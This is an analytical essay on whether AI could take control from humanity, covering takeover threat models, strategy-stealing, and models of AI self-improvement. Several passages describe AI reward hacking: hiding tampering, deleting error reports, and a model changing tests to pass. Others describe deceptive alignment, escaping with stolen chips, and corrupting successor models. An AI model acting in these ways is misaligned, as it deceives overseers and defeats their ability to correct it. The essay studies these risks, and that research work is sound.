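In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a different possibility that he called comprehensive AI services. People would get superintelligent abilities from a large collection of systems, each of which does a bounded task such as designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system that has plans of its own. Drexler expected such narrow systems to outcompete autonomous agents economically, despite the benefits of agency that Gwern describes.

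Bostrom had already raised a difficulty for this approach in *Superintelligence*. A modern economy contains an enormous range of tasks, and some would change before anyone had finished writing special software for them, so a system that can learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler answers that one of the services can be developing new services.

The AI industry has so far developed partly as each of them expected. Companies sell general models that can learn many kinds of tasks, as Bostrom would have predicted. But they mostly sell them for bounded jobs, and a customer can have one copy write a program while another checks it for faults. It is unclear how long this will last, because customers also pay for systems that can take on longer jobs with less supervision.

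### People with short-term AI against long-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people aided by AI with short-term goals. They object to imagining it as a chess match between a person and a machine, because people would use every tool they had, including AI.

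They count a goal as short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a piece of software, a bridge design or a share portfolio for the coming week. A long-term goal involves planning over long periods and among many other agents, on the scale of taking over the world. This distinction differs from the one between tools and agents, since a self-driving car acts in the world but has only short-term goals.

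On their account, AI could take control from humanity only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They argue that the second is necessary because a misaligned AI would have to be stronger than humanity at that time, not humanity today. If short-term AI is just as good at hacking, engineering and science, people will have those abilities too.

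Barak and Edelman test the second hypothesis by comparing two ways of running a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its suggestions in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Human managers then decide. In the second, an AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that may have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice that a chess player could justify only by working through thousands of replies. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would beat the adviser's, mainly because they expect extra intelligence to help less with longer-range predictions. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI that much.

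The comparison assumes that a good strategy either has a short explanation or depends on an elaborate tree of moves. But an AI chief executive could also win without exceptional foresight, by making ordinary decisions faster and in greater numbers than human managers could review. This advantage would follow from Amdahl's law, because human review would limit how fast a company directed by people could act.

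Barak and Edelman also argue that people may be able to extract short-term modules from a long-term system and use them without its goals. Researchers have begun to find useful components inside neural networks. Ideas from AlphaZero, for example, helped to improve the chess engine Stockfish, and the 2022 version beat engines trained in AlphaZero's way. Barak and Edelman add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can now learn it in a term or two.

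The Stockfish example shows that people can borrow an idea from a strong system, which is easier than extracting an ability without the system's goals. If a network's planning skill and its goals depend on the same parts, it may not be possible to separate them cleanly. Checking also has limits, since a customer who verifies that a program passes its tests may still miss a backdoor.

The second hypothesis is also stronger than a takeover would require, since Barak and Edelman take it to mean that long-term AIs would completely dominate the others. Even if long-term AI had only a modest advantage, equivalent to 50% more computing power, competing companies and armies might still adopt it. The people who were supposed to rely on short-term AI would then be relying on long-term AI instead. Whether they would resist adopting it depends on how dangerous they believed it to be and whether they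 could agree to avoid it.

### Long-term goals that nobody wanted

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply that Barak and Edelman's essay considered only one reason AI with long-term goals might appear, namely that people want its planning ability. He described two ways that training for short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals. Neither requires the AI to be better than people at long-term planning.

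One argument begins with an AI that writes software for a business. The owner could reward code that looks sensible to a reviewer, or code that works well when people run it. Running the code is usually the better test, so competition favours it. But rewarding results also rewards an AI that deletes error reports or fakes user feedback. If the owner discovers this weeks later and trains the AI on those cases, it may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to aim for results that still look good weeks later and hide its tampering for longer. Repeating the correction could select for AIs with increasingly long-term goals. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

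The other is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a goal that training would otherwise change. An AI with almost any goal for the distant future has a reason to do this, so far more long-term goals than short-term ones would lead to excellent results in training. Christiano estimated a chance of about 25% that deceptive alignment would soon become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

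The reply in defence of the essay was that its second hypothesis fails unless deception happens almost every time, because people need only some powerful AI without long-term goals. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much better than constant deception, but pointed out that people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive. This is a serious gap in the framework, because AI without long-term goals strengthens humanity only if people know that it lacks them.

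The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. People fighting an AI with long-term goals for control of a computer network would have to tell their own AI exactly what counts as an intrusion. Barak replied that security experts already catalogue and score weaknesses, and that AI would strengthen both attackers and defenders. His reply is reasonably convincing for software, but less so for areas like biological security, where nobody can quickly test whether the defences work.

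### Which premises have survived since 2022

Barak also replied to Gwern directly, arguing that most of an AI's ability comes from a system that is not an agent and that people can attach to whatever purpose they like. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, went into predicting text from a fixed collection. Further training then added a light "adapter" that turned the predictor into a useful assistant. Barak did not deny that agents would be useful, nor did he insist on keeping a person in every loop.

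This view relied on several premises about training, some of which have held up better than others. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true in 2026. Developers use it widely to train models for programming, mathematics and work with other software, and they use much more computation for it than in 2022. Models still get their starting knowledge from predicting text, but reinforcement learning has become a major source of their abilities.

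One mathematical reason for doubting reinforcement learning on long tasks is still sound. If each step carries a 10% chance of a fatal mistake, only about 0.5% of attempts at a 50-step task will succeed, so the system has very few successes to learn from. But the success rate depends heavily on how good the model is when training starts. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per step, about 61% of attempts at the same task will succeed, and the rate doesn't fall below 1% until the task is over 450 steps long. Better models can therefore learn from longer tasks, although there is still a limit on task length at every level of skill.

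Barak and Edelman also expected developers to train powerful AI on short-term objectives. This still seems true in their sense of "short-term". Programming tasks that last hours are scored at the end, and no developer has reported training a model on rewards that arrive years later. But these objectives span much more time than predicting the next word of a text, which was their standard example.

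This affects their argument about goals. They imagined an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. They saw no reason to worry, because training rewards each task separately. That reasoning applies to trade-offs between tasks, but a model can still cheat within one. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed the tests to fit its code, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a sign that training rewards cheating. This behaviour is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It does not show that the model had a goal extending beyond the task.

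The first of the two hypotheses, that powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, looks more likely than it did in 2022. The second has gained less support, because developers of AI that serves people can also use the methods that produce more capable agents, including training on longer tasks.

### Stealing the rival's strategy

Even if people can build AI that is both capable and loyal, they might still lose if human values were themselves a disadvantage. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that human values are not a disadvantage, and that a group of people with aligned AI could use any strategy for gaining influence just as well as a misaligned AI of similar size could. The influence has to be flexible, because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

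The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano's version is much looser. Jessica Taylor argued that if misaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99%, people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and using the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI does, which leaves people with 99% of the total. For example, if the misaligned AI makes money by trading, people's AI can make the same trades and pay the profits into a different account.

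Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, though not as strictly true, and lists eleven ways it might fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to align AI at all. A strategy of building a very intelligent AI is no use to people if every such AI would pursue making paperclips.

Most of the other failures would remain even if alignment were solved. Human bodies are vulnerable to disease, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered one, and people could not make the same threat in return. Human minds are also vulnerable, since a rival that can change what people want does not have to defeat the AI that serves them. But machines have weaknesses too, such as their need for power stations and chip factories.

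Bargaining can favour whoever cares least about a disaster. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat, because they don't want the world destroyed. Misaligned AIs might also find it easier than people to merge their goals into a single plan, whereas people argue about how to govern what they own together.

People also want to spend some of what they have. If the AI invests all of its 1% and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as mainly a one-time loss. He expects most short-term human wants to be compatible with defence and growth, although he says he is not confident.

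The assumption is least convincing when striking first is decisive, because the majority may learn the winning strategy only when the minority uses it, and by then it is too late to copy. Christiano's reply is that the majority need not copy the minority's plan, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. But people would have to know that the rival exists and what it is planning, and a rival with 1% of the resources would have a strong reason to hide.

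Wei Dai thinks that part of what makes an AI safe also puts it at a disadvantage. A safe AI respects what its users want now and lets them correct it, but users make mistakes and may not understand the best available strategy, so an AI that defers to them will do worse than one that does not. Christiano answers that users would ask the AI to gain influence for them and keep that influence under their control, and would leave the methods to the AI rather than give naive instructions such as "start a car company".

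To match a rival's strategy without understanding it, people have to trust their AI to run the whole contest, which makes it like the AI chief executive that Barak and Edelman expected boards to reject. If people insist on understanding each move, they keep the safety of an AI that only advises, but they may lose the symmetry with their rival that strategy-stealing depends on.

### Do good values lose?

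In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive intense competition. He distinguishes between the people or machines that do the work, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. When a parent hires someone to guard a child, the guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and the child is protected. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI. Human values could still compete, because AI could work for people as the guard works for the parent.

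An alignment tax is the performance, speed or money that people lose by making an AI safe or keeping it under human direction. Carlsmith notes that even if technical progress removed this tax, people's values could still put them at a disadvantage. They might refuse to lie or break promises when a rival would do so, or reject the most effective strategy because it involved suffering or tyranny. They might also stop to think about whether a plan was right while the rival carried on.

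Some destructive competition hurts everyone who takes part. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both have a reason to agree on limits. Agreement is much harder with what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner and would not regret the waste. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He also finds the obvious remedy, preventing such values from arising, frightening because it could require very extensive control over everyone else.

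But the locust is a special case, and Carlsmith admits he chose its values to make the problem hard. A paperclip maximiser needs resources left over to turn into paperclips, so it has to balance speed against waste much as people do, and it could gain from an agreement to limit waste. So an AI whose goal came from a training accident is not necessarily a locust, though it might still lie more readily than people would, and it would not need to keep them alive.

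Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that wants only to expand would have almost no advantage in spreading through space. He imagined one such civilisation, the Locusts, starting at the same time as a nearby civilisation, the Eudaimonians, that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until there is nowhere left to expand, and only then start using what they have gained.

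In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' only disadvantage is that their probes must carry extra information about what to do later. A self-copying probe already has to carry AI, star maps and vast technical knowledge, so Shulman estimated that these instructions might add one part in a billion to its data, which would itself be a small part of the probe's mass. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the Locusts would cover 10 billion light years while the Eudaimonians covered 9,999,999,999.99. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would make a far bigger difference.

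The result depends on a limit to how far either side can spread. The expansion of the universe sets that limit by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Without it, any difference in speed would eventually let the faster side surround the slower one. Shulman also relies on error-correcting codes to stop the probes' goals from changing as they copy themselves. He accepts that the plan takes patience, but thinks it is easier to program a probe to be patient than to find a person who is.

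Shulman's argument is convincing about the resources needed to store a goal. It is less convincing about war, because the Eudaimonians have to keep the systems they settle. If attack is easier than defence, they would have to keep putting resources into weapons instead of happy lives. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about whether attack or defence would be easier in space. More importantly for a contest on Earth, the probes carry no people and need no food, breathable air or human approval, so the example leaves out nearly all the burdens that might slow AI-assisted humanity.

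### How large a handicap would matter

A small, steady disadvantage takes a long time to change who holds most of the resources. Suppose a rival starts with 1% and people have 99%, and the ratio of the rival's resources to people's grows by a fraction g each year. They become equal after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. If the ratio grows by 1% a year, this takes about 460 years. At 10% a year it takes about 48, and if the ratio doubles every year it takes less than 7. The starting share matters less than one might expect. A rival that began with 0.01%, a hundredth as much, would need only about twice as long in each case.

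If AI speeds up the whole economy, a given proportional handicap takes fewer years to have the same effect, so measuring in calendar years can be misleading. Counting in doublings of the economy avoids this problem.

| For every 100 doublings of the rival's resources, people's double | The rival's doublings before the two are equal |
|---|---|
| 99 times | about 660 |
| 90 times | about 66 |
| 50 times | about 13 |
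| 9 times | about 7 |

In the second row, people's resources would have doubled about 60 times before the rival caught up. Growth may reach physical limits before then. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's entire output is only about 44 doublings above that. If energy use grew in step with resources, the rival would hold a little under a quarter of the total when people's share alone required the Sun's entire output. A handicap of a few per cent would therefore leave people well ahead for as long as growth stayed within the solar system.

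The last two rows are closer to what Amdahl's law gives when human checks take 10% of the original time, with and without an equal amount of physical work that both sides must wait for. These are rough upper estimates because growth may not speed up in proportion to thought. They suggest that having human values would disadvantage people less than insisting on approving each step.

The calculation leaves out force. A rival that could destroy the other 99% in a surprise attack would not need to grow faster than everyone else, whereas one that relied on growing 10% a year faster would have to keep doing so for nearly half a century without the majority noticing and shutting it down.

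## What more intelligence buys, according to models

A rival that grows 10% a year faster than everyone else needs nearly fifty years to catch up from a 1% share, but that 10% was only an assumption. The size of an AI's advantage would depend on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a system can achieve for a given increase in its ability to think. Nobody has measured these returns for machines much smarter than people. Researchers have instead modelled how an unpredictable future, problems that need too much computation, and slow experiments might limit such machines. They have also modelled AI research, where extra intelligence could help to produce more intelligence.

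### Prediction in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is worthless. If an error of size e doubles every d days, it reaches the largest tolerable size E after

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

days. The forecast horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times better add about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. The real atmosphere may be less generous, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that starting measurements ten times better would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days.

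Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts applied the same reasoning to pinball in 2023. If each bounce off a post multiplies any error in the ball's position by five, someone who knew the position to within the width of an atom could predict only about a dozen bounces before the error was as large as the ball. Heninger and his colleague Aysja Johnson concluded that a superintelligence would still be far from omniscient.

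Barak and Edelman had doubts about an AI chief executive for a similar reason. A sophisticated forecast that looks far enough ahead does no better than a simple rule such as the seasonal average, so they expected skill to matter less over longer horizons.

Barak and Edelman supported this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged about 1.2, but earned a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argued, top executives would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

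The same figures also contain evidence against their claim. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees averaged about 0.4, and those with 25 to 249 employees about 0.6, so leaders of larger firms scored higher on average. Companies also choose leaders for ambition, charm and connections, and very few people are exceptional in every respect. In any case, we can learn little from differences among Swedish men about a machine whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

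A more basic reply is that an agent can accumulate resources without forecasting details. A casino cannot predict a single spin of roulette, but on a European wheel it keeps an average of 1/37 of every bet on red or black. After 10,000 bets of one euro, it can expect to be about 270 euros ahead, and the chance that it has lost money is below 0.5%. Similarly, a company with a new, cheaper battery can profit from it without knowing what the economy will look like in ten years.

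Control can also replace prediction. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims it from rest, so the earlier bounces no longer matter. In some chaotic systems, sensitivity even makes steering easier, because a small push has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA used very little fuel to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet, through small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon.

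Chaos is therefore a strong objection to plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but a weak one to gradual accumulation with frequent corrections. A sudden takeover falls in between. Its success would depend on how large numbers of people and institutions reacted to an unprecedented event, and the AI could not rehearse it in the real world.

### Problems that take too much computation

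Some problems seem to need an impossible amount of computation however clever the solver is. The usual example is finding the shortest tour of a list of towns. The best-known exact method with a guaranteed running time takes roughly twice as long for each extra town, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method always finds the best tour, and if they are right, a superintelligence could not find one either.

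However, this result concerns perfect answers in the worst case. A delivery company needs a good route through real towns, and one 0.1% longer than the shortest would serve it almost as well. Computer scientists have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world and shown that it is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Similarly, finding a protein's best fold is intractable in the worst case, even in simplified mathematical models, yet the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well.

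For some problems, even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. One example is a long list of conditions, each of which names three yes-or-no choices and is met if at least one of them goes the right way. Tossing a coin for each choice meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, if the standard belief about hard problems is correct, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result, even on lists where every condition can be met. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too. But engineers routinely solve very large problems of this kind when checking chip designs, because real problems have structure that the worst cases lack. The reply to the no-free-lunch theorem relied on the same fact.

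Computational limits also apply to both sides of a contest, so they reduce what an AI could achieve without necessarily reducing its lead. They protect people mainly where people have deliberately designed systems that rely on them, such as encryption. A code is safe if breaking it would take longer than anyone can wait. But nobody has proved that the common codes are hard to break, and people trust them because many able people have tried and failed. *AI #197*, a late 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported that American security agencies and companies including Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. The details were still unclear when he wrote, but the episode shows that a barrier can disappear quickly if it depends on nobody having found a way past it.

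### Waiting for experiments

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked what else a task requires once intelligence is plentiful. He proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists think about the marginal returns to labour, which are low on a farm with plenty of workers but little land. The limits he listed included the speed of the outside world (cells don't divide faster when researchers think faster), missing data, chaos, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected AI to find ways around many of these over time, and guessed that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Even on this optimistic view, progress speeds up only about tenfold, while the thinking itself might become thousands of times faster.

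Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. In the earlier example of a material that fails at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, choosing tests well cuts the number needed from about a thousand to ten. No intelligence could guarantee an answer with fewer, because each test shows only whether the sample failed, and nine such results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. If each test takes a month, the work takes ten months.

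Money can shorten the search further. A laboratory that heats 31 samples at once can divide the range into 32 parts every month and finish in two months. One that heats 999 samples at once finishes in one month. A rich laboratory with ordinary scientists could therefore beat a brilliant one that had to test one sample at a time. This matters for a misaligned AI that starts with few resources, because people would own most of the laboratories.

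With better judgement, researchers can also avoid experiments that would fail. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. If AI raised this to one in two, a company would need an average of two trial programmes per approved drug instead of ten, though each programme would still take years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise expect progress to speed up unevenly. They think mathematics, computer science and computational biology would gain most, while particle physics and drug development would gain less because their experiments are slow or expensive. They still expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, mainly because the total amount of AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than the total amount of human thinking. But the example of the material that fails at an unknown temperature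 shows why discoveries may not grow in proportion to the amount of thinking.

Delays from slow physical processes affect everyone, but they could hurt a defender more than an attacker. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. However, an attacker's untested weapon may not work, and testing it could reveal the plan.

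### When AI does the research

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The technologist Ramez Naam raised a similar objection in 2014. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether the researchers' productivity grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

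Economists capture this with a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a fixed stock of computer chips can do. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling therefore takes

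$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, it slows down, even though AI is doing all the work.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to become about 1,000 times more efficient, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | over 50 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 6 years |
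| 2 | 0.71 | about 3 years |

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth would be large or last long, arguing that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an estimate that keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at the same rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But this example supports an r above 1. Over the four decades the estimate covers, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas did become harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had done the research. Chan and colleagues note that the estimate counts spending on equipment as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower.

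Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power bring only modest increases in intelligence. For instance, chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of rating points for each doubling of computing power. But an extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in the odds. Whether returns are "modest" therefore depends on the unit, and nobody knows which unit best measures power in the world.

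He is right that an increase in efficiency is not the same as an increase in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same point about recent economic models. He says they describe a "labour explosion", in which a company might run far more copies of an AI about as good as a human researcher. Ord treats this as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

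### Estimates of r

In work published by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extended below 1, and the widest ran from 0.4 to 2.7. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, assumed a similar range for r, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

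Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

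The calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three subfields, which gives an r of about 1.4. It also uses their estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster. That estimate is surprising, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed of progress, with the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion therefore depends much less on this assumption than on whether r is above 1.

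The estimates of r may be too high, because computing power was growing quickly during the years they cover and some improvements help only large systems. The transformer, for example, the neural network design behind most current language models, gives large gains when developers use a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they use little. If chips had been scarce, researchers might have achieved much less. The estimates could instead be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield.

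### Chips, training time and uneven progress

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as their AI assistants. An Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If a far larger workforce had to share the same chips, many of its members would be waiting for results.

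*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of the analysis suggests that it can do so easily, which would make an intelligence explosion possible. The other assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and suggests that labour can hardly replace chips at all, which would prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them do so more often.

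Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. When r is above 1, the simple formula predicts infinite efficiency on a definite date, which is impossible. Ord proves that growth can approach infinity that way only if the time for each round of improvement, including training, shrinks towards zero. He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could keep shortening it.

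If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very fast. Suppose an AI's capability starts at 1, and every three months it increases by the square of its current value. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. If growth were continuous instead, the corresponding formula would give infinity after three months. The difference would matter little to a civilisation trying to respond.

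Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of AI development more than others, which would probably cause temporary spurts of progress. If AI can't improve the steps that make up half the cost of training, even making the other steps free would only double overall efficiency. They also think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks with quick, clear tests, such as programming and mathematics, than across all tasks. An AI that excelled only at such tasks could speed up its own development and still be poor at winning a war or running an economy. Greater skill at AI research might eventually help with these too, for instance by producing systems that learn from very little experience.

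### How much AI already speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI companies had automated a large part of their own work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation. Independent tests of AI agents doing research have had mixed results.

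High automation need not mean much faster progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times faster. This helps explain how the same company could report so much automation but find no sustained twofold speedup in its progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described fully autonomous self-improvement as neither achieved yet nor inevitable.

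Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. They measured capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

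The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest ones. Two contributors to the work wrote in a METR note (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Newer evidence suggests that progress had sped up by the autumn. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that METR had put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster, and they now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*,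 agreed with the direction of the change in their forecast but thought some people were overreacting, since the companies had already described much of this.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can reliably complete only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts predicted.

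These findings can both be true, because AI that handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. But a twofold speed-up does not show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that together are larger than the original. A company with more productive researchers can advance faster without changing this number. A better test would be whether each new generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last, with staff and chips held constant.

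### What a head start would be worth

Self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large one. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a developer six months ahead of its rival has software about 2.5 times as efficient. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to about 13 doublings, making the leader's software about 10,000 times as efficient. The gap could be smaller in practice, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

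But the models also imply that the benefit goes to whoever has the chips. A misaligned AI that escaped with a copy of the leading company's software and gained control of 1% as many chips could run only 1% as many AI researchers. If research speed is proportional to their number, its first doubling would take about 37 years, while the company's would take 4.5 months. To keep up, it would have to steal the company's improvements or many more chips.

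A misaligned AI inside the leading company would not have this problem, because if it were doing the company's research, it would already be using the company's chips. Ord warns that a single such AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. People would then be paying to improve a rival while believing it was their own AI.

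## Lessons from evolution, conquest and human institutions

The models of self-improvement depend on numbers that nobody can yet check against the outcome of a real contest. Biology and history contain many past contests, some between very unequal sides. None involved AI, so each comparison is useful only if whatever decided the old contest would also matter in one between AI and humans.

### Humans and other apes

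Individual intelligence can't explain why people today affect the planet so much more than our ancestors did. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people with brains much like ours lived in small bands and had little effect on the rest of the planet. The standard comparison, that people have power over chimpanzees because people are smarter, doesn't account for this change.

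The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cultural learning is the main cause of humans' success as a species. People copy skills from each other and add small improvements, so groups build up techniques that no individual could have invented. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger in the Australian interior, near a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, but didn't know how to prepare it safely and couldn't work it out in time.

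Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes got about a third right. However, the children were very young, and the apes had to learn from humans rather than from other apes.

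Critics of Henrich think he gives reasoning too little credit. Steven Pinker argued in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that people overcome the defences of plants and animals by working out how things behave, and that this ability evolved together with language and cooperation. Experiments have not settled the matter. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) had chains of people adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster, and showed each person the previous person's results. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of them did not improve. When François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the experiment, understanding improved too.

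Barak and Edelman agree with Henrich that passing on knowledge matters more than the gap between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. They say Newton differed from Archimedes mainly in having more prior work to build on. They also compare human intelligence to a threshold in computing. Once a machine is flexible enough to run any program, what it can do depends on its total resources, not on the sophistication of its parts. If humans have already passed such a threshold, AI may not be able to make a second leap of the same kind.

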